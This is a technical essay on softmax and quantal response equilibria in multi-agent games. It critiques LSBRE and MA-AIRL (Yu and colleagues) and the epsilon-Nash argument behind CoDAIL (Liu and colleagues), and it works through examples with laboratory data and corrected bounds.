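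The gap disappears when the state changes linearly, costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, a case that Mehr and colleagues solve exactly. The spread of each agent's actions is then the same in every state, so no action leads to more entropy than another. The equilibrium policies are normal distributions centred on the actions that the ordinary Nash policies would choose, and raising τ widens the distributions without moving their means. For these games it is fair to describe the softmax equilibrium as "Nash plus noise". For harder games, Mehr and colleagues approximate the dynamics and costs around a trial path, solve the simpler game, and repeat.

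For finite sets of states and actions, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, count later entropy explicitly. With temperature 1, their conditions for each agent are

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − v(s))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[v(next state)]

v(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all actions b

These are the conditions for a single maximum-entropy agent, except that the reward R depends on what the other agents do. Chen and colleagues assume that each agent moves through its own states, unaffected by the others, and that R is a constant plus a weighted sum of how often each agent visits each state and takes each action there. Let C be the matrix of those weights. An equilibrium exists if each agent's own block of C has no positive curvature, meaning that no agent's reward reinforces its own habits. The equilibrium is unique if C + Cᵀ has no positive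 eigenvalue.

A one-shot, two-player zero-sum game satisfies the condition because C + Cᵀ = 0. Dividing all the rewards by τ doesn't change the sign of any eigenvalue, so a game that satisfies the condition has a single equilibrium at every temperature. The coordination game has three equilibria at τ = 0.25, so it must fail the condition. It also fails at τ = 1, where its equilibrium is unique, so the condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary.

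Chen and colleagues' setting leaves out many Markov games, because in most of them one agent's action can change another's state. An equilibrium still exists in any finite, discounted Markov game. Given the others' policies, an agent has exactly one policy that maximises return plus entropy, and that policy varies continuously with theirs, so Brouwer's theorem applies again. However, the equilibrium is not guaranteed to be unique.

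### Laboratory evidence

Much of QRE's appeal comes from experiments. One of McKelvey and Palfrey's data sets comes from a version of matching pennies that Jack Ochs ran. The Matcher got 4 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and the Mismatcher got 1 for a mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, the Matcher shows heads half the time and the Mismatcher a fifth of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed McKelvey and Palfrey's fits, which use payoffs in 1982 US cents, with a largest prize of about 1.1 cents per round. The table gives the frequency of heads.

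| Rounds | Matcher, observed | Matcher, QRE | Mismatcher, observed | Mismatcher, QRE | Fitted τ (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | 0 |

In the first 48 rounds, the Matchers favoured heads, which carried their larger prize, and the Mismatchers showed heads well over a fifth of the time. QRE correctly predicts the direction of both deviations from Nash equilibrium.

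In the first block, the fitted QRE makes the observed choices roughly 1,700 times as likely as Nash equilibrium does, assuming 128 independent choices on each side. The documentation for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria, reproduces the published likelihood using those counts. But coin-flipping by both players also fits better than Nash, and QRE makes the choices only about 15 times as likely as coin-flipping does. For the Matchers alone, Nash fits the first block slightly better than QRE. QRE's fit is more impressive in the third block, where one number fits both frequencies almost exactly. The last block has only four rounds, and the best-fitting QRE there is the Nash equilibrium.

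A harder test fixes τ in advance. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes an experiment in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit, and the other matched that price and sold less. Undercutting always raises a seller's profit, so the only Nash equilibrium is 60. When the seller with the higher price still sold 0.8 units, the average price was 121. A logit QRE with τ estimated from a different experiment gives an average of 128. When that seller sold only 0.2 units, the average price fell to 68, although the Nash equilibrium was still 60. Noise raises the average price because when one seller sometimes charges more, the other loses less by charging more, which leads both to raise their prices further.

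Evidence from the centipede game is more mixed. Two players alternate moves, and at each move the player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. In the four-move version, taking at the first move gives 40 cents to the taker and 10 to the other player. Each pass doubles the amounts and switches who would get the larger share. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes at once. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, players took at 7% of first moves, 38% of second moves, 64% of third moves and 75% of fourth moves.

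Working backwards with a softmax at τ = 50 cents gives taking rates of 24%, 38%, 76% and 96%. These rise, as they do in the experiment, but they imply too much taking at the start and too little error at the end, where the stakes are highest. Goeree and colleagues present a fit that uses a different rule, in which the odds depend on the ratio of expected payoffs instead of the difference. It gives 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against exact Nash equilibrium and for payoff-sensitive mistakes, but weaker evidence for the form of mistake that entropy maximisation implies.

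### Could it fit anything?

Haile and colleagues object that a good fit by QRE may mean very little, because the model can reproduce almost any behaviour if the payoff shocks are chosen freely. This remains true even if the shocks to all the actions must have the same distribution, as long as they can be correlated.

Their construction joins the ends of the range from −10 to 10 to form a circle. The shock to defecting is a random point on the circle, and the shock to cooperating is the point 2 units further round. Each shock on its own is uniform between −10 and 10. The shock to cooperating is 2 higher than the shock to defecting, except for the tenth of the time when it wraps past the end of the range. In the defection game, a shock advantage of 2 outweighs the payoff loss of 1 from cooperating, so these players cooperate 90% of the time.

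Goeree and colleagues call the objection "irrelevant" to standard practice, because applied work assumes that the shocks are independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, two equally good actions are equally likely, and a better action is always more likely than a worse one. In their earlier work on "regular" QRE, they impose similar properties directly, without mentioning shocks: every action has positive probability, probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs, raising an action's expected payoff raises its probability, and better actions are more likely than worse ones.

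This restriction rules out the 90%. It also restores part of what an observer can learn from behaviour, because a player who cooperates 12 times in 100 must value defecting more than cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the restriction allows any cooperation rate below 50%, which Goeree and colleagues concede is not much content. It excludes more when players have more actions, because the ranking of the probabilities has to match the ranking of the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues report that for a player with K actions, at most 1/K! of the possible behaviour qualifies, or 1 part in 120 for five actions. The logit form is more restrictive still, because with a single τ its equilibria generally form curves in the space of possible behaviour.

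I think the reply answers the claim that QRE can fit anything, but the restrictions also cause problems. If the experimenter gives each player in the defection game two identical buttons for cooperating, the softmax probability of cooperating at τ = 1 rises from 27% to 42%, although the payoffs haven't changed. Haile and colleagues point out that similar actions might well have similar shocks, which the independence assumption rules out.

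They recommend testing QRE by changing the payoffs while holding the distribution of shocks fixed, and the results they cite are mixed. A single distribution accounted for how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) rejected a fixed distribution in another set of experiments, and Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution did poorly across the games they compared. The size of the shocks seems to depend on the size of the payoffs. If so, an observer who estimates τ in one game can't safely use it to predict behaviour in a game with higher stakes.

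## What did the authors of the incompatibility claim put in place of Nash equilibrium?

Yu and colleagues replaced Nash equilibrium with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), the joint distribution that agents reach when they take turns making softmax responses to one another's current actions. They wanted an equilibrium that allows mistakes and gives an observer a usable likelihood.

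Their incompatibility claim was about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly settle whether an observer can apply maximum-entropy IRL to agents in a Nash equilibrium. They were more cautious about inference, saying that methods based on either Nash or correlated equilibrium "might lack the ability" to handle irrational experts.

A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over recommended actions in which no agent gains by departing from its own recommendation. It lets agents coordinate through a shared signal, but it still excludes dominated actions. In the defection game, an agent told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) presents methods for inferring rewards in two-player games, some assuming a Nash equilibrium and others a correlated equilibrium.

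A separate problem is that an observer comparing candidate rewards needs a likelihood, a rule that turns each reward into a probability for the recorded joint actions. Yu and colleagues object that existing equilibrium concepts define play only implicitly, as the solution to a set of constraints. The observer has to solve the constraints again for every candidate reward, and may find several solutions. In the coordination game at τ = 0.25, for example, the three quantal response equilibria (QREs) give the outcome "both left" a probability of 0.96, 0.25 or 0.0005. QRE already allows mistakes, so the objection to using it is that it defines play implicitly.

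### Responding to actions instead of policies

To build an LSBRE for a one-shot game, start from any joint action. The first agent looks at what the others are currently playing, a₋ᵢ, and redraws its own action with probability

Pᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(rᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)/τ), summed over agent i's actions b

The second agent then does the same, and so on, round after round. This process is a Markov chain, meaning the next joint action depends only on the current one. Any joint action can follow any other within a round, so the long-run frequencies settle on a single stationary distribution, the LSBRE, wherever the process starts.

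In a QRE, by contrast, each agent responds to the others' policies, averaging over the actions they might take. In the coordination game at τ = 1, an agent who can see the other's action matches it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. This is true whichever agent moved last, so under LSBRE the agents match 73.1% of the time. In the QRE at this temperature, both agents randomise evenly and independently, so they match only half the time.

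| | Both left | Both right | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSBRE, τ = 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| QRE, τ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| LSBRE, τ = 0.25 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 |
| QRE that favours left, τ = 0.25 | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 |

The turn-taking happens within a single step of the game, before the joint action takes effect. Agents who choose simultaneously can't see each other's choices, so LSBRE describes them only if something else coordinates them, such as a shared signal or rapid mutual adjustment. This is a strong assumption that QRE doesn't require.

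Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, had already proposed nearly the same solution concept, except that they pick at random which agent moves next. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls this concept the "logit equilibrium", which is easy to confuse with logit QRE. They wanted an equilibrium that always exists, is unique, and is quick to reach, but in coordination games the time needed to reach it grows exponentially as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, two agents who start by both playing left take about 44,000 turns on average before they first both play right. An observer could watch them for a long time without seeing the even split between left and right in the stationary distribution.

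### When the responses contradict each other

The softmax responses are compatible if a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditional probabilities. The LSBRE is then that joint distribution, and the turn-taking process is a Gibbs sampler, a standard way of drawing from a joint distribution using only its conditionals. Yu and colleagues give the example of agents who share one reward function, whose responses are compatible.

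Auletta and colleagues describe a wider class, potential games, in which some function Φ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches action. The stationary distribution is then proportional to exp(Φ(a)/τ). In the coordination game, Φ is the shared payoff. In the defection game, Φ is the number of defectors, and exp(Φ/τ) splits into a separate factor for each agent. So the agents act independently there, each defecting about 73% of the time at τ = 1, and LSBRE and QRE coincide.

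In matching pennies, the players' responses are incompatible, meaning they can't both be conditionals of one joint distribution. At τ = 1, the Matcher copies the Mismatcher's current coin 88% of the time, while the Mismatcher copies the Matcher's 12% of the time. Under a single joint distribution, the coins would have to match both 88% and 12% of the time.

The process still settles, but the result depends on the order of moves. Auletta and colleagues show that if the next player to move is chosen at random, all four outcomes are equally likely at every temperature. If the players strictly alternate, the coins match 88% of the time just after the Matcher's turn and 12% of the time just after the Mismatcher's. Yu and colleagues use a fixed order for one-shot games, so their equilibrium is unique only once the last mover is specified.

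They acknowledge the incompatible case and cite work showing that the procedure nearly works when the conditionals come from a large enough dataset. I don't find this very reassuring. Conditionals estimated from one dataset nearly agree because the same joint distribution produced all the data. In matching pennies, the players' responses come from opposed rewards, so more data won't make the responses agree.

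### Games with several steps

For a game that lasts T steps, Yu and colleagues work backwards. At the last step, a joint action is worth its immediate reward to agent i, and the turn-taking process gives a joint policy in each state. At each earlier step, the value is

Qᵢᵗ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + E[ Hᵢᵗ⁺¹(s′) + Qᵢᵗ⁺¹(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is a joint action drawn from the LSBRE already found for the next step, and Hᵢᵗ⁺¹(s′) is the entropy of agent i's policy there. The agents then take turns making softmax responses to Qᵢᵗ instead of rᵢ. The full LSBRE is the resulting sequence of T joint policies.

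Since the value includes later entropy, an agent in the two-door example picks the right door two-thirds of the time at τ = 1, as a maximum-entropy agent would. The definition isn't quite right at other temperatures, because it gives entropy a weight of 1 instead of τ. Under it, the agent picks the right door 80% of the time at τ = 0.5, rather than the correct 67%. This doesn't affect the algorithm, since Yu and colleagues set τ to 1 from then on.

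### From the equilibrium to MA-AIRL

Their algorithm is multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL). It starts from a theorem about trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and joint actions. Fix the other agents' behaviour, and let agent i see their current actions before choosing its own. Now give each trajectory a target probability proportional to

(probability of the environment's and the other agents' moves) × exp(Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ))

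By the theorem, agent i's softmax responses bring the actual distribution of trajectories as close as possible to this target. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(actual probability / target probability). The factor in brackets appears in both probabilities and cancels, leaving the average of Σₜ [log πᵢ − rᵢ] plus a constant. Minimising this is the same as maximising return plus entropy.

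The theorem applies the single-agent result to an agent who moves last. LSBRE treats every agent as the last mover at once, which is consistent only when the agents' responses are compatible.

An observer who wants the likelihood of the recorded joint actions still needs the stationary distribution, which in general has no formula. Yu and colleagues replace the likelihood with a pseudolikelihood, an idea they take from the statistician Julian Besag. They multiply the agents' individual responses together,

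P₁(a₁ | a₋₁, s) × P₂(a₂ | a₋₂, s) × … × P_N(a_N | a₋N, s)

and look for the rewards that make this product highest over the whole record. Each factor needs a sum over one agent's actions only. With three agents and ten actions each, that means three sums of ten terms, instead of the long-run frequencies of 1,000 joint actions.

This works well in the coordination game. Suppose the agents match 73.1% of the time, half of those times on left and half on right. Each agent's factor is then highest when matching is worth ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 more than not matching, which is the true value.

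A second theorem in the paper states that, with enough data, the pseudolikelihood leads to the same rewards as the full likelihood. The proof assumes that the conditional frequencies in the data equal the softmax responses under the true rewards. This assumption holds if the responses are compatible, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

In matching pennies at τ = 1, if the players move in random order, all four outcomes are equally common, and the pseudolikelihood implies that neither player cares whether the coins match. If they alternate and the observer records the coins after the Mismatcher's turn, the coins match 12% of the time. The observer then infers that the Matcher gains 2 by not matching, when the Matcher actually gains 2 by matching. The theorem therefore needs a condition that its statement leaves out. Two of the paper's three test tasks satisfy this condition within a single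 step, because all the agents share a reward, but the third is competitive.

In long games even the individual factors are too expensive, because normalising them involves all possible trajectories. MA-AIRL gets round this with adversarial training, which earlier researchers had used for single agents. Each agent has a learned policy qᵢ(aᵢ | s) and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and joint action came from the demonstrators:

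Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / [exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)]

Training alternates between the two. The discriminator adjusts the function fᵢ to tell demonstrations from the learned policies' behaviour, and the policy then maximises log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ). Since Dᵢ/(1 − Dᵢ) = exp(fᵢ)/qᵢ, this equals

fᵢ(s, a) − log qᵢ(aᵢ | s)

The average of the second term is the policy's entropy, so each policy solves a maximum-entropy problem with fᵢ as its reward. Yu and colleagues extract a reward from fᵢ by writing fᵢ as a reward estimate plus γh(s′) − h(s), where h is a learned function of the state. The extra term absorbs differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour.

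The learned policies depend only on the state, whereas LSBRE requires each policy to depend on the other agents' current actions as well, so the agents act independently. If training converges, each policy is a softmax response to the others' policies, and together they form a QRE under the learned fᵢ rather than an LSBRE.

Suppose the demonstrators follow the LSBRE of the coordination game at τ = 1, while both learned policies are uniformly random. The best discriminator has exp(fᵢ) equal to 0.731 when the actions match and 0.269 when they don't, so fᵢ is higher by exactly 1 for matching, as it should be. Under that reward, the uniformly random policies are the only QRE, so training can stop there. MA-AIRL has then found the right reward, but its policies match half the time, whereas the demonstrators match 73.1% of the time.

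Even this depends on the discriminator receiving both actions. In the paper's pseudocode it receives only the agent's own action, along with the current and next states. Here that action is equally likely to be either option under both the demonstrators and the learned policies, so the discriminator would learn no reward for matching.

### An inequality that leaves out entropy

Yu and colleagues also state, in their inequality (13), that no agent can do better by leaving the LSBRE:

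E[rᵢ] under (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ E[rᵢ] under (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

Here πᵢ and π₋ᵢ are the LSBRE policies, and πᵢ′ is any other policy for agent i. The inequality is false as printed. In the defection game at τ = 1, each agent cooperates 26.9% of the time and earns 1.269 on average. An agent that always defects instead earns 1 + 2 × 0.269 = 1.538. If the inequality held, the LSBRE of this game would be an exact Nash equilibrium, even though both agents sometimes play a dominated action.

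The inequality leaves out the entropy terms. The LSBRE policy has an entropy of 0.582, which brings its total to 1.851, while always defecting has an entropy of zero and stays at 1.538. Yu and colleagues justify the inequality on the grounds that each response solves an entropy-regularised problem, but this supports only the version that includes the entropies. They use the inequality to argue that certain changes to the reward do not change the equilibrium. That argument still holds after the correction, because those changes add the same amount to both sides. MA-AIRL does not depend on the error.

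### How later work took up the claim

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for sub-optimal demonstrators, Bergerson (2021) repeats the hedged claim that Nash equilibrium "may lack the ability to handle imperfectly rational agents". But Bergerson explains LSBRE using a best response from which a player can't gain by switching, which is the Nash condition. Bergerson also recommends correlated equilibrium as a more flexible alternative, although Yu and colleagues had grouped correlated equilibrium with Nash.

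Bergerson reports that the methods of Lin and colleagues recovered rewards with almost no error on two grid games, under both the Nash and the correlated assumption. Those tests had no noise, so they don't show how well the methods would work with irrational demonstrators. The survey also describes a study that applied LSBRE to road users negotiating shared spaces in Vancouver and New York City. This use suits LSBRE's assumptions better than most, because pedestrians and cyclists can see each other and keep adjusting.

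More recent papers mostly give other reasons for moving away from Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi start from exact Nash equilibrium and then add entropy, because a single observed equilibrium reveals too little about the rewards and because they expect entropy to make the equilibrium unique. Entropy guarantees uniqueness only in special cases such as zero-sum games, and the coordination game has three QREs. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* reports that the field has increasingly adopted entropy regularisation. Its main complaints about Nash equilibrium are that rewards are hard to identify and that there may be several equilibria, which are hard to compute. *DIML* (2026), which infers the rules that turn actions into payoffs, cites MA-AIRL as a method that scales to large problems through pseudolikelihood, and mentions models of bounded rationality as separate work. These papers are closer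 to Yu and colleagues' complaint about likelihoods than to their complaint about mistakes.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) uses a close relative of LSBRE in which two players revise their actions simultaneously instead of in turn. Because there are only four joint actions, the paper can fit payoffs and temperatures directly to the stationary distribution, without a pseudolikelihood. In the coordination game, simultaneous softmax responses make all four outcomes equally likely at every temperature, because players who have mismatched tend to switch at the same moment and mismatch again. The players therefore match half the time, compared with 73.1% of the time if they took turns at τ = 1.

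## How does the epsilon-Nash reply work, and is its proof sound?

Liu and colleagues' proof is sound when each agent has finitely many actions, although its epsilon can be far larger than necessary. It shows that if the demonstrators' policies maximise return plus entropy under the recovered reward, no demonstrator could gain more than epsilon in return by deviating alone. It doesn't show the reverse, and epsilon can be infinite when actions are continuous.

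### Fixing the other agents

The proof supports CoDAIL, an algorithm for imitating several agents from recordings of their behaviour. CoDAIL gives each agent a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ) that depends on the others' actions, whereas many earlier methods assumed that the agents' policies were independent. Each agent also has a learned model that predicts the others' actions from the state. As in MA-AIRL, a discriminator for each agent compares the learned behaviour with the demonstrations. Execution is decentralised, so a learned agent can't see the others' current actions and responds to its predictions of them.

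The argument takes one agent at a time and holds the others at their demonstrated policies, π₋ᵢᴱ. This leaves a single-agent problem for agent i. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, make the same reduction for one-shot games. Agent i maximises

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢᴱ) + τ Hᵢ(πᵢ)

and inferring agent i's reward is ordinary single-agent maximum-entropy IRL. Liu and colleagues take it from single-agent theory that the demonstrated policy is optimal for this objective under the inferred reward. So for every alternative policy πᵢ,

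Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢᴱ) + τ Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢᴱ) + τ Hᵢ(πᵢ)

Moving the entropies to one side and the returns to the other gives a limit on what the agent could gain by deviating:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢᴱ) − Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢᴱ) ≤ τ [Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ) − Hᵢ(πᵢ)]

In words, an agent can raise its return only by giving up entropy, and each unit of entropy it gives up brings at most τ of extra return. Liu and colleagues then define

εᵢ = τ × max over πᵢ of |Hᵢ(πᵢ) − Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ)|

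which is τ times the largest absolute difference in entropy between the demonstrated policy and any alternative. No deviation can gain agent i more than εᵢ. The same argument applies to every agent, so the demonstrators form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to the largest εᵢ.

### Random deviations need no slack

The absolute value makes this epsilon larger than necessary. If a deviation has more entropy than the demonstrated policy, the right-hand side of the limit is negative, so the deviation loses return. Liu and colleagues have this inequality in their proof, but their next step replaces the guaranteed loss with a permitted gain of the same size. The weaker statement is still true, but it makes epsilon depend on very random policies that no agent would gain by adopting.

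In the defection game at τ = 0.1, the demonstrators almost always defect. An agent who switched to tossing a coin would lose about 0.5. The limit guarantees a loss of at least 0.069, whereas the weakened version allows a gain of up to 0.069.

This is why Liu and colleagues need an extra step to argue that epsilon is small. They remove very random policies from the set of candidates, reasoning that such policies are rarely sensible solutions. The step is unnecessary, and it could do harm at high temperatures, where the demonstrators' own policies are very random. In the defection game at τ = 1, the demonstrators' policies have an entropy of 0.582, and the maximum is log 2, or 0.693. A cut-off at 0.5 would remove the demonstrated policy along with the coin toss.

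A cleaner bound comes straight from the limit. With finitely many actions, entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest for a deviation with no entropy at all:

gain ≤ τ Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ) ≤ τ log(number of actions) / (1 − γ)

The second inequality holds because each choice has an entropy of at most log(number of actions), and the discounted sum over all steps multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − γ). For a single decision, there is no factor of 1/(1 − γ).

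| τ | Most an agent could gain | Clean bound, τ × demonstrator's entropy | Liu and colleagues' epsilon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |

These are the values for the defection game. At the two higher temperatures, the largest entropy difference is between the demonstrator and an agent who never randomises, so the two bounds agree. At τ = 0.1 the demonstrator hardly randomises, and the largest difference is between the demonstrator and an agent who tosses a coin. There the published epsilon is about 1,500 times the true gain, while the clean bound is about 10% above it.

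The clean bound, τ log(number of actions)/(1 − γ), also holds under the stricter definitions of equilibrium that apply from every state, such as the one in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026). A policy that maximises return plus entropy from the start also does so from every state that play can reach, so the bound applies from each of those states. A player who deviates alone can't reach any other state, because the demonstrated policy already gives every action some probability.

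Other researchers use a bound of this form to choose a temperature. In two-player zero-sum games with rewards between 0 and 1, *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) guarantees an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if τ is at most

(1 − γ) ε / [2 (log A + log B)]

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. The temperature has to be this low partly because the result allows for a softmax equilibrium that an algorithm has found only approximately, to within ε/2. For an exact softmax equilibrium, the clean bound permits a higher temperature, (1 − γ) ε divided by the logarithm of the larger number of actions.

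### How much the clean bound overstates

For a single decision, the exact gain is easy to find. Let M be the expected payoff of the best action. The softmax policy's payoff and entropy bonus add up to the softened maximum, τ log Z, so its payoff alone is τ log Z − τH. The agent would gain the difference between M and that payoff:

gain = τH − (τ log Z − M)

The clean bound keeps the entropy bonus, τH, and drops the bracket, which is the amount by which the softened maximum exceeds the ordinary one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 1, the softened maximum is 1.680, so the bracket is 0.680. The softmax policy earns 0.660 and has an entropy bonus of 1.020. Subtracting the bracket from the bonus leaves 0.340, which is what the agent would gain by always taking the best action. Garrido-Merchán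 warns that when τ falls from 1 to 0.1, the softened maximum drops by about 0.68 even though the policy hasn't got worse. He therefore recommends measuring the gain from deviating under the original payoffs.

The bound is loosest when the agent's options are equally good. In the two-door example at τ = 1, where all rewards are zero, the maximum-entropy policy has entropy log 3, so the clean bound is 1.10, while the true gain is zero.

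With two actions, there is a limit on the gain that depends only on the temperature. If the worse action costs g, the agent plays it with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/τ)) and gives up g each time, for an average loss of

g / (1 + exp(g/τ))

A mistake loses little when g is small and is rare when g is large, so the expected loss peaks in between, at g ≈ 1.28τ. The loss there is 0.278τ, below the general bound of τ log 2, or 0.693τ. The defection game at τ = 1 comes close to this worst case, with a loss of 0.269. For a single choice among ten actions, the worst possible loss is 1.10τ, against a general bound of 2.30τ.

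### Continuous actions

The clean bound relies on entropy never being negative, but the usual measure for continuous actions such as steering angles, differential entropy, can be negative. It is defined as −∫ p(a) log p(a) da, where p is a probability density. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it equals ½ log(2πeσ²), which goes to minus infinity as σ shrinks to zero. The entropy difference therefore grows without limit as a deviation concentrates on a single action, and Liu and colleagues' epsilon is infinite unless they exclude such deviations. These deviations matter most because an agent with a single best action would gain most by always taking it.

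The clean formula also cannot be applied as it stands, because the demonstrator's entropy may be negative. The formula would then imply that the best deviation loses return, which is false. The entropy depends on the units too, since measuring an action in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100.

One alternative is to measure entropy against a reference distribution over actions, as in *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (2022). This removes the dependence on units but doesn't restore the bound. Entropy measured this way is at most zero, but it still goes to minus infinity as a policy concentrates on a single point of a continuous range.

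No bound that depends only on τ can work. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 if it falls in a target interval one millionth wide, and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, the softmax makes each point in the target about 22,000 times as likely as a point outside it, but the agent still hits the target only about 2% of the time. It could gain about 0.98 by always aiming at the target. Narrowing the target further brings the gain as close to 1 as one likes, at any positive temperature. The discrete bound has the same problem. Dividing the range into n equal actions gives a bound of τ log n, which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

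Smooth payoffs can behave much better. Suppose the expected payoff falls off quadratically around the best action m:

Q(a) = Q(m) − ½ k (a − m)²

The softmax density is proportional to exp(−k(a − m)²/(2τ)), which is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ/k. The average loss is ½ k times the variance:

½ k × τ/k = τ/2

The curvature k cancels out of the average loss. A larger k increases the loss from an error of a given size, but it also makes the agent's errors smaller, and the two effects balance exactly. With d action dimensions, k becomes a matrix K and the covariance is τK⁻¹. The average loss is then half the trace of K × τK⁻¹, which is dτ/2. A driver who chooses both steering and acceleration (d = 2) would lose τ on average.

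In the linear-quadratic games that Mehr and colleagues solve exactly, the same loss arises at every step. The demonstrators are at an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, with ε equal to τ/2 per action dimension per step, discounted if the game discounts later rewards. So the reply's conclusion holds in these games, even though its general proof gives no finite bound. Reaching that conclusion for other continuous games requires knowing something about the shape of the payoffs.

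### What the proof takes for granted

The starting inequality assumes exact recovery, meaning that maximising return plus entropy under the inferred reward gives back the demonstrated policy. The result behind this comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). In that paper's version of maximum-entropy IRL, the policy must match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, rather than average features. Because the entropy is strictly concave in those frequencies, the solution is unique and matches the demonstrator.

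Ho and Ermon prove this for finite sets of states and actions, and only when IRL puts no penalty on the reward function. Their practical algorithm, on which CoDAIL builds, does use a penalty. Its learned policy minimises

(divergence from the demonstrator's frequencies) − τ × (policy's entropy)

where the divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of frequencies are identical. Unless the demonstrator's policy already has the most entropy possible, moving slightly towards more randomness raises the entropy at almost no cost in divergence. The learned policy is therefore a little too random. If a demonstrator cooperates 26.9% of the time in a single decision and τ is 0.05, the value that Liu and colleagues use, the minimum is at about 28.7%.

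Errors this small hardly affect the bound. Let δ be the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best total of return and entropy under the recovered reward. Adding δ to the right-hand side of the starting inequality gives

gain ≤ τ Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ) + δ

For a single decision, Sun and colleagues' formula for this shortfall is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the demonstrated policy from the optimal one. In the example, δ is about 0.00004, while τ times the demonstrator's entropy is 0.029.

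The correction also covers demonstrators who always defect, even though no finite reward recovers their policy exactly. Their entropy is zero, and δ shrinks to zero as the inferred penalty for cooperating grows, so the bound on the gain also shrinks to zero.

Exact recovery determines behaviour only in the states that the demonstrators visit. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves this for any policies with matching frequencies. This is harmless when the demonstrators give every action some probability, but it matters when they play an exact Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, suppose A always stays out because B would fight. B's move never appears in the record, so an imitator of B that shares would match the record perfectly. A could then gain 1 by entering. The paper also shows that in longer games such gains can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), even when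 the imitators reproduce the demonstrators' frequencies exactly.

The proof also assumes that the observer knows the other agents' demonstrated policies, which CoDAIL has to estimate. The derivation includes a weight to correct for errors in these estimates, but Liu and colleagues set it to 1 in practice, which ignores the errors. In a one-shot game, if the estimates change the expected payoff of any policy by at most κ, the bound grows by up to 2κ, which can exceed the entropy term. In the coordination game, misjudging the other agent's probability of choosing left by 0.05 can add 0.10 to the bound, while the entropy term is at most 0.035 at τ = 0.05.

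Calling the result an epsilon-Nash equilibrium also assumes that the policies are independent, which is how Bergerault and colleagues, like most researchers, define the term. Liu and colleagues designed CoDAIL for correlated policies. Suppose the demonstrators follow the LSBRE of the coordination game at τ = 1 and match 73.1% of the time. An agent who could see the other's action would gain 0.269 by always matching it, which is within the clean bound of 0.582. The inequality therefore still holds, but the demonstrators aren't playing independently, so they aren't in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. They are in an approximate correlated equilibrium, because an agent who sees only its own recommended action can gain no more than one who also sees the other's.

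### Is it an equivalence?

Liu and colleagues used the word "equivalent", but their proof supports only one direction. If each of a set of independent policies maximises return plus entropy against the others, together they form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for the epsilon above. For equivalence, the policies in every epsilon-Nash equilibrium with that epsilon would also have to maximise return plus entropy in this way, and most do not.

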